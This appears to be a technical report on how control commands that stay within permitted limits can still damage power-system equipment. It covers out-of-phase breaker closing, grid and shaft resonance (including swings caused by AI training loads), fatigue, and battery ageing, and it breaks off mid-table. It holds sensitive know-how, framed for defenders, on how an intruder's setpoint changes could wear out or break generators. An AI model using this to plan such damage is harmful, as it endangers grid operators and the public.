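The accidents are weaker evidence about damage. Inspectors found no damage that they could attribute to the closings. Two sections of insulating bushing failed an electrical test, but the cause was unclear. Such torques add to the fatigue of a shaft even when it survives, and the utility could not determine how much of the machine's life had been used up. According to the same paper, an out-of-phase closing damaged the rotor of another generator, an 800 MVA steam unit, which put it out of service for 98 days and cost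 about $16 million.

### Checking before the breaker closes

EPRI calls the synchronism check the most effective protection against out-of-phase reclosing. A synchronism-check relay compares voltage, frequency and phase on the two sides of a breaker. Its contact is wired in series with the closing circuit, so a closing command cannot reach the breaker until all three are within tolerance. Weiss objects that such a relay will not protect a generator from Aurora. This is true if the relay is fitted only at the generator, so EPRI and Zeller want one on every breaker that could rejoin the two systems. Zeller adds that the relay must supervise every path a closing command can take, including the manual switches.

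At BC Hydro, the check was present but gave the wrong result. Nagpal and colleagues therefore recommend that the synchroniser and the checking relay take their readings from separate voltage transformers, and that staff verify the wiring before closing the breaker for the first time. An intruder who can change a relay's settings creates a similar problem. Zeller suggests supervising that relay with a second one that has no communications link and is in a location with its own physical security. *S3A* applies the same principle by putting its safety controller on separate hardware.

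Utilities can also delay reclosing to give the generator's protection time to disconnect the machine first. A delay is cheap, but it does not test whether the two sides match. If the separated generator is supplying a balanced local load, its protection may detect nothing while the phase slowly drifts, and the breaker may still reclose when the two sides are out of phase. A stricter version locks the breaker open until someone resets it. This interferes with automatic reclosing and remote control, which utilities use to restore power quickly after a fault.

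Dedicated relays at the generator instead monitor for signs of separation, such as a rapid change in frequency combined with a growing phase difference, and open the generator's own breaker before another breaker can reconnect it. Separation is difficult to distinguish from an ordinary large change in load. EPRI rates one such design as unlikely to trip by mistake but only moderately dependable at catching a real separation. Zeller warns that any extra device wired to trip a generator may shut it down needlessly because of a bad setting or a maintenance error.

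BC Hydro has used another kind of dedicated relay for at least 20 years. It trips the generator when a large current appears just as the breaker closes, so it can shorten the surge but not prevent it. In 2021 it was armed only for the generator's 16-kilovolt breaker, which was already closed, but the faulty closing took place at a 500-kilovolt breaker. Tripping the larger breaker could be dangerous because a breaker interrupts alternating current as the current passes through zero, and after an out-of-phase closing that may not happen for some time. Five of the utility's newer 500-kilovolt breakers had failed in ten years while interrupting currents similarly offset from zero. One suggested remedy is to trip the generator's own breaker instead, or at least to sound an alarm, which would have prevented the second accident.

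### What utilities have installed

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, warned the industry about Aurora in June 2007. In October 2010 it issued a recommendation and required nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners to report their progress every six months, but it did not require them to install anything.

By 2013 two manufacturers, one of them SEL, were selling relays with Aurora protection for less than a few thousand dollars each. Power Magazine reported that only two utilities were installing them, both in trials meant to show that the devices would not make the grid less reliable. Weiss wrote in 2020 that no other utilities had joined the Defense Department's programme. In October 2025 he said the industry's interest had remained low, citing anecdotal evidence and utilities' answers to a congressional survey from around 2012,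 but he gave no count of installed devices.

These figures probably understate how many generators have some protection. NERC let each owner choose a remedy, and a count of special devices would miss a utility that turned on synchronism checks or closing delays in relays it already had. But no public record shows which breakers have those functions enabled, so nobody outside the utilities can tell how many generators are still unprotected.

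## Forced oscillations and resonance in grids and turbine shafts

The generator in Idaho broke under a dozen or so violent shocks. Much smaller changes in power can strain a shaft or make a whole grid swing if they repeat at a natural frequency of the shaft or grid. Engineers call an oscillation forced when a periodic input sustains it, as opposed to one that grows out of the system's own instability. Faulty valves at power stations have caused several forced oscillations in North America, and data centres that train AI models now produce periodic swings in power during normal operation.

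### How a small push produces a large movement

The simplest model of resonance has a single mode, which is one pattern in which a system can swing, such as one end of a shaft twisting against the other. Let *x* be the displacement and *u* the push, scaled so that a steady push of 1 holds the system at a displacement of 1. Then

*x″* + 2*ζω*₀*x′* + *ω*₀²*x* = *ω*₀²*u*

Here *x″* is the acceleration and *x′* the velocity. The natural frequency *ω*₀, in radians per second, is 2π times the number of swings per second. The damping ratio *ζ* measures how quickly a free oscillation dies away.

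Suppose the push varies as *A* sin *ω*₀*t*, exactly at the natural frequency. A steady oscillation of the form *x* = −*X* cos *ω*₀*t* then fits the equation. The acceleration term and the stiffness term (the first and third) cancel, so only damping opposes the push. What remains is 2*ζω*₀²*X* sin *ω*₀*t* = *ω*₀²*A* sin *ω*₀*t*, which gives

*X* = *A* ÷ 2*ζ*

When driven at its natural frequency, a system with a damping ratio *ζ* of 0.01 moves 50 times as far as it would under a steady push of the same size. At other frequencies, the amplification is 1 ÷ √[(1 − *r*²)² + (2*ζr*)²], where *r* is the driving frequency divided by the natural frequency.

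| Driving frequency ÷ natural frequency | Amplification at 1% damping | Amplification at 10% damping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 1.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Resonance takes time to build. If the system starts at rest, the amplitude after a time *t* is about (*A* ÷ 2*ζ*) × (1 − e^(−*ζω*₀*t*)). The amplitude reaches 63% of its final value after 1 ÷ (2π*ζ*) cycles and 95% after three times as many. With 1% damping, this takes about 16 and 48 cycles respectively, and with 10% damping, fewer than 2 and 5. Lighter damping makes resonance stronger, but the push has to match the natural frequency more closely and stay in step for longer.

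A defender can use the formula in reverse to find how much the power can safely vary. Suppose an idealised shaft has one mode with 1% damping and can bear an oscillating torque of 20% of its rating indefinitely. At the natural frequency, the power may then vary by no more than 20% × 2 × 0.01, or 0.4% of the rating, either side of its average. A static bound that lets the power range from 40% to 100% of the rating permits a variation of 30% either side, which is 75 times this limit. A rate limit restricts fast swings more than slow ones, but it may still allow a swing of 0.4%.

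### Slow grid modes and fast shaft modes

Generators hundreds of kilometres apart can swing against each other through the lines that join them, like weights joined by springs. These grid modes have frequencies of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 Hz, so each swing takes about one to ten seconds. NERC's *Interconnection Oscillation Analysis* (2019) measured six dominant modes in the three main North American grids and found average damping ratios of about 9 to 16%. At those ratios, the formula for amplification at resonance gives only three to five times.

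A turbine-generator has much faster modes of its own. Its turbine sections and generator are heavy rotors in a row, joined by lengths of shaft that twist slightly. *Data Center Load Fluctuations and Impact on Generation*, an EPRI presentation (Arritt, Prescott and Chitic-Foldi, 2026), gives a range of 5 to 55 Hz for these torsional modes.

Torsional modes also have much less damping. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that, once excited, they take 4 to 30 seconds to fall to about a third of their amplitude. For an idealised mode at 20 Hz, this corresponds to damping ratios of about 0.2% to 0.03%, and the single-mode formula would give amplifications in the hundreds or more. The torque in a real shaft grows less than that because the shaft has several modes, and a swing in electrical power pushes each with only part of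 its strength. It also grows slowly. If the decay takes ten seconds, the push has to stay in step for about 30 seconds, or 600 cycles, to produce nearly its full effect.

Torsional resonance has broken shafts in service. Hossain and colleagues cite the Mohave plant in southern California, where the shaft system failed in 1970 and 1971. The plant's transmission line contained series capacitors, which let a long line carry more power but give it an electrical resonance. That resonance interacted with a torsional mode of the machine, so the oscillation needed no periodic load to drive it.

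### A loose connection in Florida

On 11 January 2019, an electrical connection failed at a power station in Florida, and the whole eastern grid of North America began to oscillate. A control meant to protect the station's steam turbine caused the oscillation, according to NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019).

If a generator suddenly loses its load while steam keeps flowing, the turbine can overspeed. To prevent this, the control compared the steam flow with the generator's electrical output and shut a set of steam valves if the two differed by more than 20%. It calculated the output partly from a voltage transformer whose connection had come apart. The calculated output fell far below the real one, so the control shut the valves even though the generator had not lost its load. The real output then dropped too, the mismatch disappeared, and the valves reopened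 after a preset delay. Power rose, the mismatch returned, and the valves shut again.

Each cycle took about four seconds. The unit's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to trough, and power flows as far away as New England swung by about 50 MW.

The plant measured its power with three transducers and required two of them to agree, but all three took their voltage from the same failed connection. The protective relays, unlike the checking relay at BC Hydro, used a separate voltage transformer, which kept them from acting on a false reading. Because that transformer's readings were sound, the relays detected no problem and did not trip the unit. They were not set up to detect valves that kept opening and closing.

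The operators received an alarm for the lost voltage signal but could not see the one for the overspeed control. They saw the valves moving but did not find the reason, and after 18 minutes the plant's superintendent tripped the turbine. Operators in other control rooms had noticed the oscillation, but their shared hotline was out of order, so they had to telephone one another individually. They did not confirm the source until several hours after the oscillation stopped.

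NERC gives three conditions for a forced oscillation to resonate strongly with a grid mode:

- its frequency is close to the mode's
- the mode is poorly damped
- the source is in a place where the mode responds strongly.

The Florida event met the first and third conditions. The mode's damping ratio was 12.9%, which corresponds to an amplification of about four. At 3%, the same valves could have produced an amplification of about 17.

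At a 230-kilovolt substation, the voltage swings doubled from about 4 to 8 kilovolts during the event, although the turbine's own swings stayed constant. This doesn't fit the simple model, in which 12.9% damping should have brought the voltage swings almost to full size within 15 seconds. NERC could not explain why they kept growing.

The valves made only movements they were designed to make, and no single movement endangered the grid. Because the danger came from repetition, NERC recommended that designers keep such timers away from the periods of grid modes, and that a control that stays in this condition trip the unit after a short time.

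Similar faults had occurred before. In 2005, a failed valve at a plant in Alberta caused 20 MW swings there, and for about five minutes the flow on the lines between California and Oregon swung by 200 MW. Those lines carry the combined swing of many generators, so the tenfold difference does not directly measure 1 ÷ 2*ζ*. In 2016, a faulty valve at a nuclear station in Mississippi caused 200 MW swings at the plant and 40 MW swings on a line about 1,400 miles away. NERC judged the resonance in the events it analysed to be mild, but warned that conditions could have been worse.

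Operators can also mistake a forced oscillation for an unstable grid. In 2015, a small generator in Nevada swung by about 6 MW near the frequency of a western grid mode, and monitoring software wrongly reported that the mode had lost most of its damping. The distinction affects what operators should do, because disconnecting the source stops a forced oscillation but does not stabilise an unstable grid. In August 1996, an oscillation in the western grid did lose its damping, and it grew until the voltage collapsed and the grid split into four parts.

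### The oscillations before the Iberian blackout

Two oscillations preceded the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), called both forced and attributed them to possible internal anomalies in a generating plant. But the final report, which a European panel of 49 experts published in March 2026, treats only the first as forced.

According to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the report attributes the first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, to converters, the power electronics that connect equipment such as solar farms to the grid. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a known grid mode in which large areas of continental Europe swing against each other. The Spanish broadcaster laSexta's *Las claves del gran apagón* describes the two oscillations the same way.

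These accounts identify a type of equipment but not a specific installation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, names no plant in its statement on the findings. The slides for its media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), don't name one either, and according to the slides, the panel did not intend to assign liability. Red Eléctrica's claim about a single plant may still be right, but the panel's published summaries don't confirm it. ENTSO-E does not list an attack among the causes.

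The oscillations contributed to the blackout indirectly. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to run at a higher voltage. One minute before the collapse, no notable oscillation remained, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. Generators then began disconnecting because of high voltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

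### Why AI training makes power demand swing

Training a large AI model causes periodic swings in power demand even when every machine works correctly. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, using data from Microsoft's data centres. Tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) each process a share of the training data, drawing close to their maximum power. They then exchange results to keep every copy of the model identical. This exchange requires little calculation, so their power can fall almost to the idle level. No processor begins the next step until all have finished the exchange, so their power rises and falls together, changing the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts in extreme cases.

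The researchers recorded the power of a large training job and found that most of the energy in its swings lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, a band that overlaps the grid modes. The paper puts the resonances of turbine shafts at about 7 Hz and above, so it overstates the match when it also calls the band close to them. The risk to shafts comes from weaker components at higher frequencies, which any abrupt, repeated change in power contains.

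Choukse and colleagues also misread the grid's damping. They treat NERC's percentages as ratios greater than 1, and warn that periodic loads could be dangerous even so. A mode with a damping ratio above 1 would not oscillate at all. The real ratios are around 0.1, so some amplification is to be expected. They are still right on the more basic point that a large training job's power draw could swing by much more than the Florida turbine's 200 MW.

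Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated AI data-centre loads on a simplified model of the western North American grid. Oscillations could become stronger when the loads kept to a narrower band of frequencies, when single sites were larger, and when the sites were spread out. The first result follows from the resonance formula, because a more regular load can concentrate more of its swing on one mode. The simulations' assumptions include a 30% fall in power during each exchange and a rate of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second. Ko and Zhu acknowledge that no public measurements exist for the newest generation of data centres.

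Data-centre operators can reduce the swings at the source. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that gives processors dummy calculations whenever their power starts to drop. It slowed training by less than 5% but used extra energy and computing resources. Nvidia's GB200 processors can instead hold their own power above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power, training used 10.5% more energy. Because a processor may briefly exceed its rating by a tenth, its power can vary by about 20% of the rating even at that setting. A 100 MW job could therefore not meet a utility's 10 MW limit on variation. Batteries in the server racks would waste less energy, but they cost more and take up space.

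### How much of the swing reaches a shaft

Arritt and colleagues modelled a large thermal unit and a large nuclear unit near a fluctuating load. A swing equal to 4% of the generator's rating produced these shaft torques:

| Unit | Swing at a torsional frequency | Swing away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 104% of rated torque | 4% |
| Nuclear | 48% of rated torque | 4% |

The thermal result is close to the torque from closing a breaker 10° out of phase, which a generator can tolerate occasionally. Here the torque would recur many times a second for as long as the load kept oscillating at the same frequency. However, the amplification depends on damping, and it fell from 26 to 16 when the modellers set the thermal unit's damping to 1%. Models predict torsional frequencies accurately, but manufacturers often document damping poorly, so Arritt and colleagues consider it difficult to set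 a firm threshold at a torsional mode.

Real loads may rarely produce the worst-case torque on a generator shaft. *Understanding Risks to Synchronous Machines Due to Load Variability* (Isaacs, 2026) presents a study of a 100 MW generator close to a load of similar size. When the load swung between 25 and 100 MW at the shaft's torsional frequency, the alternating torque was about five times the rated torque. When the load followed a profile resembling measured AI training, the alternating torque was only 4% of the rated torque. Adding a component at the torsional frequency to that profile raised the alternating torque to about 100% of the rated torque.

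Isaacs says a load could behave like the worst case, since nobody will guarantee what future GPUs will do, but he doesn't say how likely that is. To build up an oscillation, a load swing needs a steady phase as well as the right frequency and size, because a swing that keeps stopping or shifting its phase pushes against the oscillation it has just built up. Ko and Zhu assume that the length of a training step varies by about 10% between steps. A load that irregular could hardly stay in phase with a shaft's oscillation for hundreds of cycles, although faster patterns within a step might be steadier.

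Researchers also disagree about how to calculate a generator's share of the swing. Hossain and colleagues use a standard calculation of steady power flows, then work out the largest load swings that would use up none of the shafts' fatigue life. Arritt and colleagues also favour simplified grid models and doubt that detailed simulations are reliable enough to set limits. *DC-TORQ* (2026) objects that simple estimates omit how the network and the shafts interact at different frequencies. The figures Isaacs presents support this objection. When the load swung by about 77 MW, the generator supplied 33 MW if the swing was slow but only 12 MW if it was at the torsional frequency, yet the smaller share produced more than twenty times the torque. Assuming a fixed share could therefore give badly wrong results at the torsional frequency, where accuracy matters most.

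Hydroelectric units appear safer than steam and gas turbines. *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations* (2026) simulated two units at about 80% of rated power while a nearby load swung exactly at each shaft's torsional frequency. The stresses stayed within the safe region, with safety factors of 5.9 and 3.8. The paper attributes the advantage to hydro units' higher torsional damping, but the result depends on the assumed damping and material strength.

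In *Effects of AI Training Power Fluctuations on Hydro-Generator Systems*, Chatterjee, Biswas and Kincic (2026) varied the weight of a simulated turbine and found larger shaft torques when it was heavier relative to the generator. Kaplan turbines, which resemble ship's propellers, are often relatively heavy in this way. The researchers also found that below 0.1 Hz, the governors that control the water flow may reinforce an oscillation instead of damping it, though retuning them could reduce that risk. The work is still in progress and has so far relied on simulation.

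### Deliberate forcing and the defences against it

An intruder who controlled a generator's setpoint or a large load might try to cause the same oscillations. A grid or shaft responds the same way whether or not the swing is deliberate, so the simulations of data centres also suggest what such an attack could do. Their most severe results assume a large swing close to the generator, an accurate match with a poorly damped mode, and enough time for the oscillation to build. A setpoint is also a poor way to excite a shaft, because steam valves, which could follow a four-second cycle in Florida, are too slow to follow a torsional mode at 20 Hz.

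In such scenarios, protection might act before equipment is damaged. In *Analysis of Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Induced by AI Data Centers*, Azizi, Babaei and colleagues simulated a 1,000 MW data centre whose demand swung by 200 MW for four seconds. The oscillation kept growing after the data centre returned to steady power, and by 50 seconds the generator's output was swinging by about 396 MW. They write that protective relays would in practice have operated well before then. The example is also unusually unstable, as it uses a standard test system with a series-compensated line, like the one at Mohave. Because the oscillation grew after its cause had gone, it was not simply a forced one.

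Added damping can be very effective in such models, though neither of the following results comes from equipment in service. When Azizi and colleagues connected a large battery controlled to oppose oscillations, the final power swing fell from 396 MW to about 3 MW. *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) reports that a device combining voltage support with energy storage greatly reduced the shaft torque in a simulation where the load swung between 60% and 100% of its rating at a torsional frequency.

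Protective relays are most likely to intervene when an oscillation drives voltage or frequency outside the range they allow. In the Azizi simulation, the grid's frequency eventually swung between 57.5 and 62.5 Hz, which ordinary relays would detect. But in Florida, relays did not intervene during the 18 minutes that a turbine drove oscillations across the eastern grid, and a person had to stop it. A shaft can also be under heavy torsional stress while the electrical swing at the generator is only a few per cent of its rating.

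Arritt and colleagues point out that standard mechanical design does not cover oscillating torque from large loads, and that the industry has relied on generator protection to handle grid disturbances. Isaacs recommends that owners at least monitor generators for these frequencies, perhaps add a protective trip, and inspect the machines more often until they know more. Sensors that measure twisting are available, but they need a set threshold to trigger a shutdown, and owners of many older machines lack the design data to choose one.

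## Fatigue, thermal cycling and worn actuators

Even without resonance, a part can wear out under ordinary loads that repeat often enough. Each time a boiler starts, a pump's output changes or a valve moves, the equipment loses a little of its life. Engineers have rules for adding up this damage, and can use them to calculate how much harm a controller could do with commands that are harmless one at a time.

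### How a crack grows

Fatigue cracks usually start where the shape of a part concentrates stress, such as at a hole, a sharp corner or a flaw in a weld. Each load cycle then lengthens the crack slightly. When the remaining metal can no longer carry the load, the part breaks suddenly, often with little visible warning. Stopping the machine doesn't repair the metal, so damage from separate periods of use adds up.

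Engineers measure fatigue life by loading test pieces repeatedly until they break. Over much of the range, the results follow a stress-life curve:

*N* = *C* · *S*^(−*m*)

*N* is the number of cycles to failure, and *S* is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. *C* and *m* are constants fitted to the tests. With *m* = 3, a typical value for welded steel, doubling the stress range divides *N* by 2³, or 8. *Wind turbine blade load characterization under yaw offset at the SWiFT facility* (Ennis, White and Paquette, 2018) uses *m* = 10 for the fibreglass in wind-turbine blades, which makes their life far more sensitive to the stress range.

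| Increase in stress range | Damage per cycle, *m* = 3 | Damage per cycle, *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 3.4 times | 58 times |
| 100% | 8 times | 1,024 times |

Some steels also have an endurance limit, a stress amplitude below which cycling does practically no damage. This limit falls when a part carries a steady load. Hossain and colleagues base their limits for data-centre power swings on the endurance limit and use a straight-line rule to calculate how far it falls. Under that rule, an idealised steel with an endurance limit of 300 megapascals (MPa) and a breaking strength of 900 MPa can bear an amplitude of only 200 MPa on top of a steady 300 MPa. A higher power setpoint therefore leaves less room for oscillation, and separate limits on the two would not account for this.

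### Adding up unequal loads

Real loads are irregular, so engineers first have to decide what counts as a cycle. In rainflow counting, they count each small interruption as its own cycle, then treat the rest of the record as if the interruptions had not happened. For example, if the stress in a part rises from 0 to 80, dips to 60, climbs to 100 and returns to 0, they count one cycle of 20 and one of 100. Measuring each rise and fall separately would understate the damage, because it would split the climb from 0 to 100 into two smaller ones.

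Miner's sum then combines cycles of different sizes:

*D* = Σ *nᵢ* ÷ *Nᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of cycles of one size that the part has gone through, and *Nᵢ* is the number of that size that would break it. The rule predicts failure when *D* reaches 1.

Suppose a part can survive 10,000 cycles with a stress range of 100. With *m* = 3, it can survive 80,000 cycles with a range of 50. If it goes through one large cycle and ten small ones every day for ten years, *D* is 3,650 ÷ 10,000 + 36,500 ÷ 80,000, or about 0.82. The small cycles account for more than half of that total.

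The sum ignores the order of the loads, which affects how cracks grow. One heavy load can leave the metal around the tip of a crack in compression, which slows the crack during later, lighter cycles. Light loads followed by heavy ones may do more damage than the sum predicts. Apparently identical test pieces also fail after very different numbers of cycles, so a sum of 0.82 does not guarantee that 18% of the life is left. A defender has reason to keep an extra margin because an intruder can choose the order of the commands.

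### Ten thousand starts

A part rated for 10,000 start-stop cycles will last about 27 years at one cycle a day but only about 417 days at one cycle an hour, even though no single start exceeds a limit in either case.

The earlier calculation for the tank's pump left out the load in each swing, which the stress-life curve accounts for. If the stress range is proportional to the change in speed and *m* is 3, narrowing the permitted band from 30 points to 15 cuts the damage per swing to an eighth. Each swing also takes half as long at the same rate limit, so twice as many fit into a day. The daily damage falls to a quarter, and the pump reaches its design total in about 100 days instead of 25. Halving the rate limit instead would only extend the time to about 50 days.

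### Why thick parts crack when temperatures change

Temperature changes can stress a part even when nothing pushes on it. When hot steam enters a cold turbine, the inner surface of the casing heats first. The cooler metal behind it keeps it from expanding freely, which puts the surface in compression. When the turbine cools, the surface shrinks first and goes into tension. One start and one stop therefore make one stress cycle. Where the stress is highest, the metal deforms permanently in each cycle, and cracks can appear within a few thousand cycles.

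Thickness matters a great deal. If steam heats one face of a flat wall at a steady rate and no heat escapes from the other, the temperature difference between the faces settles at

Δ*T* = *RL*² ÷ 2*a*

where *R* is the heating rate, *L* the thickness and *a* the metal's thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through it. For steel, *a* is roughly 10 mm² per second. At 5 °C a minute, a 50 mm wall develops a difference of about 10 °C and a 100 mm wall about 42 °C. A thin tube can therefore tolerate a rate of heating that would crack a thick casing.

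A rate limit is more useful here than it was for the pump. Thermal stress is proportional to the heating rate, so with *m* = 3, heating half as fast cuts the damage from each start to an eighth. But the limit has to apply to the metal's temperature, and engineers have to choose the right value.

*Flexible Coal*, by Cochran, Lew and Kumar, reports that the owner of a North American coal-fired power station tried cooling its boilers faster after a shutdown, so that crews could repair a tube and have the unit running again within two days. The temperature changes stayed within the equipment's specification. After a year, the units had noticeably more failures from corrosion and cyclic fatigue, and the failure rate fell as soon as the owner went back to natural cooling. The paper gives no failure counts, and other conditions may have changed too, but the fall after the practice ended makes a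 coincidence less likely. This is unusually direct evidence of damage inside a permitted limit at a working plant.

At the same station, the damage took years to appear. Its designers expected it to run continuously, with a few cold starts a year, but its units have averaged about 1,760 starts each, 523 of them cold. In 2004 its forced outage rate, a measure of unplanned unavailability, reached 32%, compared with a typical 6.4% for coal plants that run continuously. Cochran and colleagues attribute this to damage that had accumulated in the 1990s. The station still kept cycling for decades, with modified equipment and stricter procedures. For example, the owner keeps the feedwater within 30 °C of the temperature of one thick-walled pipe, while the boiler's manufacturer recommends keeping it within 37.8 °C.

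*Power Plant Cycling Costs* (Kumar, Besuner and colleagues, 2012) compared many plants and found that the median cold start cost about 1.5 to 3 times as much in maintenance and replacement as a hot start. Faster changes in load also did more damage, most visibly in coal units. This supports the station's experience, but the two sources are not independent, because Kumar worked on both and his employer advises power companies on cycling damage. A hot start may still do more damage than a cold one to specific components, according to an engineer quoted in EPRI Journal's *Understanding the price of flexible operations*. A plausible example is cold feedwater entering a hot pipe, which can crack the pipe.

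Power electronics go through thermal cycles on a much smaller scale. The converter that drives a pump contains silicon chips soldered to a metal-coated base and connected by fine aluminium wires. Aluminium expands several times as much as silicon when heated, so each change in current strains the joints. Eventually a wire lifts off or the solder cracks. A chip can heat and cool within seconds, so changes in load too brief to affect a turbine casing can still wear out the converter.

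### Converting starts into running hours

Manufacturers and insurers often express the wear from starts as extra running time. AEGIS's *Steam Turbine Equivalent Operating Hours (EOH)*, a paper from an insurer of power companies, gives a common formula:

Equivalent hours = actual hours + 25 × number of starts

A turbine that starts once a day and runs for 16 hours accumulates 41 equivalent hours a day, while one that never stops accumulates 24. Suppose both need a major inspection at 50,000 equivalent hours, the low end of the range AEGIS suggests. The first is then due after 3.3 years and the second after 5.7, although the first has run for far fewer hours.

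AEGIS also proposes a longer formula that counts other kinds of harsh operation. Each hour below 15% of rated output adds another 20 equivalent hours, because condensing steam can erode the blades and low flow can make them vibrate at resonance. At a constant setpoint of 10%, the turbine would accumulate 504 equivalent hours a day and need its inspection after about 99 days. AEGIS calls its figures illustrative and gives no measurements to support the individual weights, so this result points to a risk but shouldn't be read as a prediction.

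Other weights have equally uncertain origins. The US grid operator PJM counted a start as 5 hours for gas turbines derived from aircraft engines and 10 hours for industrial ones (*Cyclic Peaking and Starting Factors*, 2012). PJM could find no clear source for these values and thought they might be out of date.

The gas turbine maker GE rejects the conversion, according to PJM. It counts starts and hours separately, and maintenance is due when either count reaches its limit. Williams's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor* gives the usual limits for a rotor inspection as 5,000 starts or 200,000 hours, both weighted for severity. If every start and hour has a weight of one, a turbine that starts daily and runs for 16 hours each time reaches 5,000 starts in under 14 years, after only 80,000 hours. Power Magazine reports that many other suppliers have also moved to separate counts. Separate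 counts make physical sense because long running at high temperature damages metal mainly by creep (slow, permanent stretching), while starts damage it mainly by fatigue.

Load changes between starts are easy to overlook. *Methods to Establish Turbo Generator Outage Intervals* (Ilie, 2022) lists four influences on a generator's equivalent hours: running, slow turning while out of service, starts, and load changes. The formula in the 1991 and 2010 editions of the method had only three terms, and none was specifically for load changes. If a controller kept a generator running but swung its output all day, the swings might therefore have barely affected the equivalent hours.

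### Wear in valves, switches and compressors

Actuators wear out by moving. A valve's stem rubs against the packing that seals it, so wear depends on how far the stem travels and how often it reverses. Small movements around a setpoint can add up to a long distance. An idealised valve that moves between 49% and 51% open every ten seconds makes 8,640 moves a day of 2 percentage points each, equivalent to about 173 full strokes, compared with two for a valve that opens fully each morning and closes each evening. Dampers, the hinged plates that regulate air in ducts, wear similarly at their bearings and linkages.

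A contactor, the heavy-duty switch that connects a motor to its supply, wears each time it operates under load because an electric arc forms as the contacts separate and burns away a little of their metal. Short cycling, which means stopping and restarting after brief runs, also wears compressors. At each start, a motor connected directly to the supply draws several times its normal current, which heats its windings, and the compressor's bearings may turn briefly without a full film of oil. Many control systems therefore enforce a minimum time between starts, which slows the wear but does not limit the total number of starts.

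Wind-turbine engineers have standard measures for this kind of wear. A turbine controls its power partly by changing the pitch of its blades, the angle at which they meet the wind. Pitch travel is the total of a blade's pitch movements over a period, and the actuator duty cycle is the average pitching speed as a share of the maximum. A rate limit alone permits a duty cycle of 100%, because the blade can move constantly at full speed.

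In simulations, the choice of controller changes these measures considerably. *LIDAR-Assisted Exact Output Regulation for Load Mitigation in Wind Turbines* (2019) compared three controllers over a simulated hour of turbulent wind, and two of them needed significantly less pitch travel than the baseline. Less travel reduces bearing wear, and gentler pitching also reduces variation in the wind's force on the tower. *Fault-Tolerant Individual Pitch Control of Floating Offshore Wind Turbines* (2020) substantially reduced the duty cycle by restricting pitch movements to one and two cycles per rotor turn.

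*The helix approach* (2019) simulated a turbine that pitches each blade separately to mix the slow air behind the rotor with the faster air around it. This helps turbines downwind, though the actuators' duty cycle was higher than with a method that moves all the blades together. All three studies calculated how much the blades moved, but none measured wear in a real pitch bearing.

### Measured loads on wind turbines

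Researchers have measured turbine loads in the field at different settings of yaw, the direction the rotor faces. Operators may turn a turbine partly away from the wind to steer its wake, the slow and turbulent air behind it, past the next turbine. To compare settings, researchers calculate a damage equivalent load, which is the constant load range that would cause as much fatigue damage over a set number of cycles as the irregular loads they recorded.

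Ennis and colleagues measured bending at the blade roots of a research turbine in Texas over five days in July 2017. Offsets to one side increased the fatigue load from bending out of the rotor's plane, while offsets to the other side reduced it. The load from bending within the plane showed the opposite trend. Wind is usually faster higher up, so the force on a blade varies as it goes round. An offset could reduce the out-of-plane load because turning the rotor can partly balance this variation. With *m* = 10, a 10% reduction in the equivalent load would cut fatigue damage by about two-thirds.

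In the data where wind speed varied strongly with height, a yaw offset of about 10 to 12° gave the best combination of load and power. But wind speed affected the loads as much as the offset did, so the same offset could put more or less load on the blades from one hour to the next. The five days also had unusually little turbulence, and the fatigue calculation used only 60 seconds from each record, which excludes slower load cycles.

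*Assessment of wind turbine component loads under yaw-offset conditions* (Damiani, Dana and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer test on a 1.5 MW turbine in Colorado. For six months, the turbine alternated hourly between facing the wind and pointing up to 25° to either side of it. Sensors recorded loads on the blades, main shaft and tower. The offset's effect on loads varied with the component and wind speed, and the measured trends agreed well with detailed simulations.

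Simpler models can be misleading. One that assumed steady wind and rigid blades predicted that a 25° offset to the favourable side would reduce the variation in lift along the blade by about 66%. But when Damiani and colleagues used a fuller aerodynamic model, opposing effects made it hard to tell whether either side was better.

The effects on neighbouring turbines are also uncertain. Damiani and colleagues cite 1999 research in which running in another turbine's wake raised fatigue loads by up to 15%, and they suggest that steering the wake away could reduce the loads on the turbines behind. A 15% higher load on a fibreglass blade would roughly quadruple its fatigue damage. But Thedin, Barter and colleagues (2025), in *Load assessment of a wind farm considering negative and positive yaw misalignment*, write that wake steering increases power but also raises fatigue loads on downstream turbines.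 Both could be right, because a wake that misses the next rotor reduces its loads, while one that covers half the rotor makes each blade pass in and out of slower air on every turn. A limit on one turbine's yaw angle cannot distinguish these cases, because the effect also depends on the wind direction and the position of the next turbine.

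## Battery ageing within the permitted operating range

A lithium-ion battery loses capacity even when idle, at a rate that depends on its charge level and temperature. Every charge and discharge adds to the loss. Software often controls when charging and discharging happen, both in large batteries that store energy for the grid and in electric vehicles that can send power back to it (vehicle-to-grid, or V2G). That software can wear out a battery years early while staying within the limits that protect the cells.

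### What the battery management system enforces

A battery management system (BMS) measures a pack's voltages, currents and temperatures, and disconnects the pack if one of them goes out of range. It also estimates the state of charge (the share of the pack's capacity currently stored), which no sensor can measure directly.

| Limit | Immediate harm it prevents | Wear it still permits |
|---|---|---|
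| Maximum cell voltage | Overcharging, which can start a fire | Weeks spent almost full |
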